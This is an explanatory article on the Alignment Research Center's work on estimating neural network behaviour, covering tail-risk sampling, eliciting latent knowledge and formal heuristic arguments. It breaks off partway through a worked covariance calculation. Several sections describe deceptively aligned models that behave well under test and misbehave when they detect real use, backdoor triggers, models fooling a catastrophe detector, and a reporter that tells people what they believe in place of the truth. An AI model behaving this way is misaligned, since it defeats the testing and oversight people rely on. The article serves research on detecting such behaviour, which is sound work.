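# Theoretical computer scientists at the Alignment Research Center and the search for heuristic explanations of neural networks

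## What ARC is and what a reader needs to know first

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of artificial intelligence as a problem in mathematics. It studies whether one can work out how a neural network will behave by analysing the network itself, instead of running it many times and observing its outputs. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to its staff page. He had just left OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique behind ChatGPT (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He later worked in the US government and now leads ARC again. ARC Evals, a team that tested the abilities of existing AI models, became the independent non-profit METR in December 2023, while the theory group remained at ARC.

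ARC uses "alignment" to mean training AI systems to be helpful and honest, so that they do not try to manipulate or deceive their users. ARC expects current training methods to fail badly at this if developers scale them up far enough. This expectation is a premise of the work, but most of the mathematics makes sense without it.

### A fully specified computation that nobody can predict

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Here $M$ denotes the architecture (the fixed pattern of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps), $\theta$ the weights, and $M_\theta(x)$ the output on an input $x$. A one-unit example is $M_\theta(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2)$, which with weights 2 and −1 turns the input (3, 1) into 5. Large language models combine layers of such units with other components, and their $\theta$ has billions of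 entries. Training adjusts the weights in small steps towards values that give good outputs on examples, and the weights stay fixed once training stops.

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can compute its exact output on any input, but having the weights doesn't tell them how the network behaves across all the inputs it might meet. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), written by a physicist after a two-week visit, contrasts this with ordinary software, which can be enormously complicated but can still be broken down into subroutines that a person can follow. Nobody has yet managed to break down a large trained network that way, so people learn how it behaves by running it.

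A theorist will notice that the safety question can take the form of a single number. Suppose a second program $C$, a "catastrophe detector", reads the network's output and returns 1 if acting on it would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Then the chance of catastrophe, when inputs come from some distribution $D$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,],$$

the average value of a function whose code is entirely in hand. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* builds a simple alignment scheme on this quantity: search for input distributions that make it large, and at the same time train $M$ to make it small. The scheme needs a fast and accurate way of computing the average, and that is the part ARC works on.

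It also needs the detector, and this part has not been fully reduced to mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that nobody currently knows how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never set off. A model cleverer than its detector might also learn to fool it. What to align a system to is a further question, and ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has lately spent very little time on it.

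### Circuits, running time and hard cases

Theoretical computer scientists study what computers can and cannot do with limited time and memory. They tend to ask about the simplest machines that still capture the difficulty, and ARC often uses Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes bits as input, passes them through gates that each compute an AND, OR or NOT, and outputs one bit. For example, the circuit ($a$ AND $b$) OR ($a$ AND $c$) OR ($b$ AND $c$) computes the majority vote of the bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. A neural network with suitable weights can imitate any such circuit, so whatever is hard for circuits in general is hard for networks in general.

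A problem is "hard" here if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Evaluating a circuit once takes polynomial time, because each gate takes one step. Finding a circuit's average output by trying every input takes much longer, because a circuit with 100 input bits has $2^{100}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{30}$. Most complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact average for every circuit, or even decide for every circuit whether it ever outputs 1.

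That belief is about the worst case, the hardest circuit anyone could construct. The average case, a typical instance drawn at random, can be far easier. For example, the simplest version of quicksort sorts a shuffled list quickly but an already sorted list very slowly. The distinction matters to ARC because an estimator might do well on nearly all networks with random weights and still fail on one whose weights a person or a training process has arranged in a way that misleads it.

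ARC tends to judge algorithms by the worst case. Its researchers are dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as they can describe a plausible way it would eventually fail, which lets them reject most ideas on paper without writing code. ARC acknowledges on its website that this approach may discard methods that would have worked by exploiting some helpful structure in realistic models.

### Proofs, heuristic arguments and samples

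A three-bit majority circuit outputs whichever value most of its input bits have. It outputs 1 on exactly half of its eight inputs, because flipping all three bits always flips the output. This one-line proof also works for any odd number of bits.

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity using an assumption that nobody has justified. Each AND gate in the circuit outputs 1 on a quarter of the inputs. If we assume the three gates are independent, the chance that at least one outputs 1 is $1 - (3/4)^3$, or about 0.58. This is too high because the gates share inputs. Two of them output 1 together on an eighth of the inputs, rather than the sixteenth that independence would imply. Using the true overlaps lowers the estimate to one half. In general, heuristic arguments give estimates that may be wrong, and a later argument can correct them by accounting for more structure. A valid proof never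 needs such a correction, but for most questions about large networks, nobody has a proof.

A sample average requires no view of the wiring at all. Run the circuit on 100 random inputs and report the share of 1s.

*A Mike's-Eye View* gives an example in which the heuristic estimate and the sample average differ more. What fraction of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors? (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three, an odd number.) Someone who samples factorizes a few numbers at random and reports the share that came out even. Someone who reasons heuristically can assume that even and odd are equally common and that the answer for one number gives no information about another, and so start from one half. Suppose both check the same 100 numbers and 60 come out even. The sampler reports 60 per cent. The heuristic reasoner has learned only about those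 100 numbers, so the estimate rises from one half by about ten parts in a billion.

Number theorists have proved that even and odd are about equally common, but the presumption of independence remains unproved. ARC does not claim that anyone will ever prove it. It conjectures that if the presumption were false, some further heuristic argument would reveal the failure and correct the estimate. This conjecture applies to all of mathematics, and much of ARC's agenda depends on it.

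Training selects a model's weights because the resulting outputs look good to the trainers, and it could conceivably select weights that fool them. This is the reason for refusing to generalize from 100 checked cases, which can otherwise seem perverse. The refusal has little benefit for prime numbers, because the integers were not selected to look good to the people who sample them.

### How far sampling goes

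Sampling is still very hard to beat. If the output of a function has variance $\sigma^2$ over its inputs, the average of $N$ independent samples has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The variances of $N$ independent draws add up to $N\sigma^2$, and dividing the total by $N$ to get the average divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$. Neither the number of possible inputs nor the size of the network appears in this formula. A billion-weight model therefore needs no more samples than a small model with the same variance to reach the same accuracy, though each run takes more compute.

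*Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits. A naive heuristic argument estimates its average output at 0.5, but the true value is about 0.49. An output that is 0 or 1 about equally often has a variance of roughly one quarter, so an average over 10,000 samples has an expected squared error of 0.000025 and a typical error of 0.005. That is half the gap between the naive estimate and the true value, which is small enough to notice that the estimate is off. Halving the error would take four times as many samples.

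The formula implies that sampling estimates the rates of rare events poorly. If a model fails once in a million inputs, a million samples give a typical error as large as the failure rate. If $N$ tests turn up no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about $3/N$. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare bad behaviours will occur. The physicist who visited ARC says that testing might establish a failure rate of at most $10^{-6}$, while a system that billions of people will use for years might need something like $10^{-30}$, and nobody can run enough tests to establish that.

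Understanding a model's structure could in principle close the gap. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an analyst who looks inside the detector and finds that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the analyst also has reason to think the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$. The visiting physicist compares this to how engineers vouch for a bridge by attaching numbers to the physical reasons it should stand.

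The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden trigger switches on all three at once, the true rate is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. An analyst therefore needs an explanation of the model that would reveal any such trigger. ARC imagines this explanation written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to compute an estimate. ARC does not expect people to be able to read it, since it may be as long as the network itself and just as opaque.

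### Deceptive alignment

The trigger may also be something the model is looking for. A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves its other goals. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that avoids proposing a doomsday device throughout training, but looks for chances to propose one when the proposal would cause real harm.

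Developers usually address bad behaviour on unusual inputs with adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and the developers retrain the model until those inputs no longer do. This helps with ordinary faults, though users may later find inputs the red team never thought of, or attack the model with more resources than the red team had. Deceptive alignment is a worse problem because the model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Passing tests bounds the failure rate only on inputs like those tested, and if the model can tell tests from real use, that bound doesn't cover real use. If the model misbehaves only when it sees evidence that no tester can forge, such as a run of news stories from a year that has not happened yet, developers learn nothing new from more tests of the same kind, because the model will pass them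 all.

ARC's theorists expect that even a model that is very good at deception should occasionally misjudge its situation and act badly during a test, perhaps once in a trillion inputs, whereas a benign model has no hidden intent to reveal. Estimating that probability from the weights would distinguish the two without anyone having to find an input on which the model fails. The estimate would not have to be accurate, as long as it showed that the model would deliberately cause harm under some conditions. ARC has spent most of its history working, under different descriptions, on whether such an estimator can exist for a large trained network.

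### The agenda by date

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed how it describes its aims. Its website used to give the goal as formalizing explanations of network behaviour to recognize when a new input might lead to something anomalous. The current version gives the goal as outperforming random sampling. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* sets out the published work up to October 2024 in order, and later posts continue the sequence.

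- 2021: eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer.
- 2022: heuristic arguments, and the attempt to give them a formal definition that would let them serve as explanations of neural networks.
- 2024: backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger, and rare failures, the subject of ARC's first empirical paper, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarizes.
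- 2025: the no-coincidence conjecture, a formal version of the idea that sufficiently surprising mathematical facts have explanations, and the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that an estimator working from a network's structure, given suitable extra information about that structure, can always do at least as well as sampling at equal cost.
- 2026: random and trained networks, with a public contest, which the Alignment Research Center runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve on its estimates for networks with random weights.

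## Eliciting latent knowledge, the first problem offered to theorists (2021–2022)

In December 2021 ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long report on the problem of getting a model to report what it knows (ELK), and invited others to work on it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

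### The vault and the camera

The running example is the "SmartVault", a building that protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and moving parts and too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained network that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and another model learns to imitate the scores. A search procedure then looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would score well.

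The scores depend only on the video. A plan that stops a robber can produce the same video as one that lets the robber swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A powerful search might therefore choose a plan that only looks safe. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because a more capable system might defeat those too. The owner would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

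However, if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the model "knows" about the tampering, though the paper doesn't claim to have a formal definition of knowledge. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and get an answer based on that information, the search could discard the bad plans without the owner having to understand how the tampering worked.

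### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers need correct answers to train the reporter, but people can give these only for situations they understand. The simplest plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on people's answers about what happened. The developers would hope that the reporter also answers truthfully about tampering that no person could detect.

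To see how this could fail, the authors suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a network of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which depend on which, that can be used to calculate how likely each fact is given the others. They suppose that people reason with a different Bayes net. For example, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

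Let $z$ stand for everything the predictor has inferred about a situation, and $v(z)$ for the video it predicts, together with the list of actions. Two quite different reporters could answer a question $q$:

$$\text{direct translator: } t(q, z), \qquad \text{human simulator: } h(q, v(z)).$$

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones and uses them to answer the question. To find the diamond, for instance, it goes through the points in space and checks which human category each one falls under. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If asked whether the diamond is there when it is gone but still appears on camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

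People understand every situation in the training data, so $t(q, z) = h(q, v(z))$ on every example and both reporters get the same score. Nobody can say in advance which one training will produce. If the people who label the examples make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same ambiguity in a chatbot. Training it on questions that people can already answer rewards it equally for telling the truth and for telling people what they think is true.

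### Propose and refute

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people label the examples, but doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If neither argument works, the builder has to propose something else.

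The breaker has to show that the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a question it understands, despite having the information to answer correctly. Disputes about what counts as a diamond don't qualify. The builder's honest system has to train and run on about as much computation as the original and predict about as well. Without this requirement, a builder could force the predictor to reason in human concepts from the start. A reply in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains why ARC was not looking for this. The best predictor might use concepts that people can't understand, and a developer who insisted on familiar ones could lose out to a competitor who did not. The reply adds that the approach might work in practice if the loss is small and developers coordinate.

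Theorists who judge algorithms by their worst case work in much the same way, since one bad input refutes a claim about all inputs. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives the example of a graph with two dense clusters and only two edges between them. The theorist asks what the algorithm would do on such a graph, and usually sees the problem without drawing every edge.

Christiano would count it as success either to find an algorithm for which nobody can think of a plausible story of failure, or to combine the stories about many failed algorithms into an explanation of why the task is impossible. Such an explanation would play the role of a lower bound, a theorem that no algorithm can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of time or memory.

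Christiano acknowledges that the comparison is limited. Nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a theorist can specify a graph, so it is less clear what counts as a hard case. He expected this to make it much harder to interest traditional theorists. He cites the precedent of early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

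A breaker's story can also turn out to be impossible. Christiano describes one about "imitative generalization", a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can use to make good predictions. In the story, the best such model simulates individual atoms and reads its predictions off the simulated computer that stores the data, without connecting the atoms to anything people care about. He then noticed that the AI would have to simulate its own computer in full detail, which is impossible. But the same problem came back when he replaced the atoms with a simpler model that was still alien to people.

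### Better training data

Developers could separate the two reporters by finding examples where they know the truth but a person who sees only the video and the actions would get the answer wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering. The operator can label the example correctly, so a reporter that copies the observer will score worse on it.

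The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a very careful observer instead of a typical one, and report what that observer would conclude after checking all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would detect any attack a human operator could carry out, but would still miss one that depends on physics no human knows.

The builder can respond by having AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder examples. The simulator also improves, because it now imitates the best-informed people the assistants could produce. The teaching might also take too much computation, since a network that predicts how proteins fold could need far less training than one that can explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does. If people instead adopted the predictor's whole model of the world, they might be no better able to label the examples, because that model might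 have no variable for "diamond".

### Penalties on how the reporter works

The authors also consider choosing between the reporters by the way they compute their answers. Training would then minimize

$$\text{answer loss} + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ is a penalty that ought to be larger for the human simulator, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

A penalty on complexity may not favor the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary may be very long. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The imagined "humans" in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells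 that makes up each object, while the simulator needs only the rules by which the objects seem to behave, so the simulator is simpler if the objects consist of enough cells.

Another proposal is to penalize a reporter for using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and some time later the screen rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait to see whether the video will give the theft away. The builder therefore sets

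$$R = T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{reporter}},$$

where $T_{\text{read}}$ is the computation needed to produce the variables that the reporter reads, and $T_{\text{reporter}}$ is the reporter's own computation. Without $T_{\text{reporter}}$, the reporter could read only the raw inputs and repeat the predictor's work itself at no cost.

In the breaker's counterexample, the predictor is so large that each further variable takes a great deal of computation. The reporter can therefore save time by looking for any argument that settles the answer early. An honest reporter would stop once it could establish that the diamond will be in the room. A reporter that also stops when it can establish that people will *believe* the diamond is in the room will sometimes finish sooner. If this ever saves time in training without reducing accuracy, training can favour the second reporter.

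Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and plans to steal it only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. The reporter looks no further than that moment and answers that the diamond is safe, which is the mistake the penalty was supposed to prevent.

The story only has to be possible, and it does not show that a real predictor would be large enough for training to favour this shortcut. The penalty also seems to have helped, because the bad reporter now searches for evidence about the diamond as well as about human beliefs, and so may contain an honest translator along with a harmful shortcut. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that improved penalties would force a typical bad reporter to contain such a translator,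 which researchers might then be able to extract. It is more hopeful about penalizing slow reporters than complex ones, because the predictor has already done much of the computation the translator needs. It does not rule out a set of training questions hard enough to make the simulator reliably slower than the translator.

Another proposal is to check for suspicious patterns across many inputs. Suppose that repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. When this happens, the predictor gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and successful protection of the diamond 1 per cent. People who do not understand the mechanism give each 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe about half the time, and in those cases the simulator splits the probability equally between tampering and protection. Over all these inputs, its average probability is 25 per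 cent for each, but almost zero for both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. Developers could penalize this pattern, because the translator's answers do not show it.

A bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would first need to identify where human expectations are wrong, and doing this by running the full predictor many times might be slower than honest translation. The breaker therefore supposes that a much smaller model could reveal the errors. If the human Bayes net has size $N$ and the predictor's has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ might be enough, and the reporter could run it many times with little computation.

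After all these rounds, the authors doubted that ELK had a single fundamental obstacle rather than a series of technical difficulties with particular approaches. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year.

### The prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contest existed mostly to find people for ARC to hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

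The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers entries received before 14 January. ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It was still deciding on later entries and kept the contest open until 15 February. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks, according to the copy that lists the winners by name. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. ARC would also have paid $15,000 for proposals from Holden Karnofsky, but he sat on its board.

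ARC awarded prizes for useful ideas and did not require a solution. It promised to publish summaries of the proposals with counterexamples, and ELK remained an open problem afterwards. Some participants built on each other's work. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the winner of an earlier, retroactive prize wrote that a comment by Scott Viteri had roughly doubled their chance of having the idea. The winner had suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money. Viteri also won $10,000 in the first round for his own proposal.

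### Objections to the worst-case standard

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. In *My research methodology* he put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. He said this estimate came largely from optimistic intuitions, and feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about the method. His main argument that it was feasible was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. This argument is weaker for ELK than for an ordinary theory problem because, as he admitted, the alignment problem is stated very imprecisely.

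Commenters on the essay disputed Christiano's intuition that people should be able to avoid building an AI that deceives them and resists correction. One argued that optimizing hard for almost any goal produces such behaviour by default. Christiano compared this behaviour to a computer sending your keystrokes to a stranger after you unzip a malicious file. Insecure software may do this by default, but well-written software never should, whatever the file contains. He saw no similar reason why anyone should be able to build a bridge that stands up even in the worst case. His optimism therefore depends on alignment being more like software security than bridge building, which he supported with intuition rather than proof.

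The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. This low bar could lead ARC to reject algorithms that would work. For example, a simple complexity penalty might be enough if translating from real networks into human concepts turns out to be easy, but ARC would already have discarded it.

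Others objected that nobody expects to train networks like those in the stories, which simulate physics or make deductions from a list of axioms. Christiano replied that powerful models will probably take some steps of this kind, among many others. He knew of no alignment method that works because a model is messy, so he doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. His argument is a good reason to test methods on simple cases first, but a weaker reason to reject a method that fails on them.

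Many machine-learning researchers also told ARC that theoretical work lacks feedback from experiments. Christiano and colleagues replied that the game provides its own feedback, because they treat an idea as a failure if they cannot make it precise. Christiano did not think theory could replace experiments. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter, and he wanted both kinds of work to go on at once.

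### From honest answers to reasons

ARC had tried to pick out the honest reporter by its answers, size, speed and consistency, but for each test it had found a possible bad reporter that did at least as well. An appendix to the ELK report describes the difference between good and bad cases in another way. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Usually this is because nothing has happened to it. But someone may have replaced it with an identical chair, in which case it looks the same because that person chose a good match. The two cases differ in why the chair looks the same, and the owner of the vault likewise needs to know why the diamond on the screen looks the same.

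The report lists among its promising leads an approach based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator and the human simulator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons, which might allow developers to tell them apart. The report warns that this approach would probably run into philosophical problems that alignment researchers had worked on for years, but it expresses hope that having two specific reporters to compare would help.

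ARC's later plan for solving ELK centered on the reasons for a model's predictions. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. Usually it predicts this because it has inferred that a person is standing there and has worked out how light will reflect off their face. On a new input, it might make the same prediction because it has inferred that someone will feed the camera a picture. The plan is to find an explanation for the usual predictions and then check whether a new prediction happens for the same reason, which is a form of anomaly detection.

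No algorithm can carry out that check until someone defines what it means for a prediction to happen "because of" an explanation. A formal definition would also help with finding explanations, because if a program can verify whether an explanation is good, looking for one becomes a search problem with a clear objective. ARC saw no simple reason to expect the search to be fast, and considered this the main technical risk. It was more optimistic about defining explanations and checking predictions against them, and expected significant progress on both within six months. ARC set out to find a formal account of heuristic arguments to serve as the definition.

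## Formalizing heuristic arguments (2022–2024)

In November 2022 ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked for a program that would assess heuristic arguments much as a proof checker assesses proofs. They listed the properties it should have and explained why their own best candidate was inadequate. Most of the paper is about prime numbers and circuits, and neural networks come up mainly in a short appendix.

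### Twin primes and Fermat's last theorem

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. By the prime number theorem, a whole number near $n$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln n$. If we presume that "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, the density of twin primes near $n$ is

$$\frac{1}{\ln n}\times\frac{1}{\ln n}=\frac{1}{(\ln n)^2}.$$

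This predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The expected number of pairs grows without limit, so if we also treat different pairs as independent, the probability of infinitely many twin primes is 1.

The estimate needs a correction, because divisibility by small primes links the two events. A random $x$ and $x+2$ are both odd half the time, and independence would make that a quarter, so the prime 2 doubles the estimate. For an odd prime $p$, the chance that $p$ divides neither number is $1-2/p$, where independence would give $(1-1/p)^2$. Multiplying the corrections together gives

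$$2\times\prod_{p\ge 3}\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2}=2\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{15}{16}\times\frac{35}{36}\times\cdots\approx 1.32.$$

Counts of actual twin primes seem to agree with the corrected figure, but it also has no proof.

The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, again with probability 1. But one of $x$ and $x+1$ is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for a connection that nobody had noticed yet. Christiano and colleagues call conclusions that can be revised in this way "defeasible".

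Their treatment of Fermat's last theorem shows how large a revision can be. The theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Fix $a$ and let $b$ be no larger than $a$. The sum then lies between $a^n$ and $2a^n$, a range of $a^n$ whole numbers. It contains $a$ numbers of the form $a^n+b^n$ and about $(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)a$ perfect $n$th powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of matches is

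$$\frac{a\times(\sqrt[n]{2}-1)\,a}{a^n}=\frac{\sqrt[n]{2}-1}{a^{\,n-2}}.$$

For $n=4$, adding this up over every $a$ gives a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution exists. Checking a small case, discarding multiples of smaller solutions and looking at remainders after division by 5 all change the estimate, but it stays between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent.

For $n=3$ the sum grows without limit, though very slowly, so the argument predicts a solution with probability 1, but there are none. The argument doesn't account for an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew the identity centuries before anyone proved the full theorem. Similar reasoning correctly predicts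 that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has infinitely many solutions, though they are sparse. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none, and Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988. The smallest solution has $d=422{,}481$.

The failure for $n=3$ fits ARC's conjecture that every badly wrong heuristic estimate results from an overlooked argument. In 2023 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar idea, the no-coincidence principle, and ARC later proposed a formal version. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for checking their judgement.

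Number theorists already had partial formalizations. In 1936, Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that contains each number $x$ with probability $1/\ln x$, and expecting the primes to have any property that the random set almost certainly has. Mathematicians have to judge case by case when the model applies, and its estimate of the number of twin primes leaves out a factor of 1.32. Letting an argument prove any property of the primes and then treat them as random in all other respects might repair the model, but it would also let someone reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property.

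### Six properties

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator, written $\mathbb{G}$, takes a quantity $X$ and a set of arguments and returns a number, $\mathbb{G}(X\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, even when the set is empty. The estimator does not find the arguments itself. It takes a set of them, rather than the single proof a checker needs, because a later argument can overturn an earlier one.

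Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant $c$ is $c$.
- Estimates are linear, so $\mathbb{G}(aX+bY)=a\,\mathbb{G}(X)+b\,\mathbb{G}(Y)$ for the same set of arguments.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that $X\ge 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- An argument that is irrelevant to $X$ leaves the estimate of $X$ unchanged.
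- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\mathbb{G}(XY)=\mathbb{G}(X)\,\mathbb{G}(Y)$.

The researchers could state the fourth and sixth properties only informally, and they knew of no estimator with all six. Respect for proofs is easy to achieve on its own. An estimator could accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and return the midpoint of the best proven bounds. But suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator estimates each as one half. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear. In a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman studied how an estimator for Boolean circuits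 could combine linearity and respect for proofs.

The definition also covers sampling, because a program that averages a circuit's output over random inputs is an estimator. ARC wanted estimators that deduce a circuit's behaviour from its structure, but couldn't turn this into a definition. Banning randomness would not be enough, because a deterministic program could choose its test inputs with a complicated, random-looking function and reveal no more about why the circuit behaves as it does than ordinary sampling would.

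Since they had no complete definition, they proposed a test based on a collection of informal heuristic arguments that mathematicians find convincing, along with the answers those arguments give. An estimator passes for a given argument if it produces the right answer when supplied with some formal version of that argument, and if its answer stays about the same whatever misleading arguments an adversary adds. ARC planned to keep some examples private so that nobody could pass by writing the expected answers into the estimator.

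### One circuit by hand

Boolean circuits are a simpler place to start than the whole of mathematics. Consider

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)\ \text{OR}\ (x_1 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

on three random bits, and call the two AND gates $a$ and $b$. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, works through the circuit keeping one number per gate, the estimated chance that it outputs 1, and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. Each AND gate gets $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The OR gate gets

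$$1-\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2=\tfrac{7}{16}.$$

In fact the circuit outputs 1 when $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, which has probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$. Mean propagation overestimates this because $x_1$ feeds both AND gates, so they tend to output 1 together.

Covariance measures this tendency. It is the difference between the average of a product and the product of the averages, $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Covariance propagation keeps an estimate of it for every pair of values in the circuit. When it reaches a product $XY$, it works out the covariance with any other value $Z$ by the rule

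$$\mathrm{Cov}(XY,Z)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)\,\mathbb{E}[X].$$

An AND gate multiplies two bits, so the rule applies here. A random bit has variance $\tfrac14$, and $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,x_1)=\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac18.$$

Applying the rule again to $b=x_1x_3$, and using the fact that $x_3$ is independent of $a$, gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,a)=\tfrac18\times\tfrac12+0=\tfrac1{16}.$$

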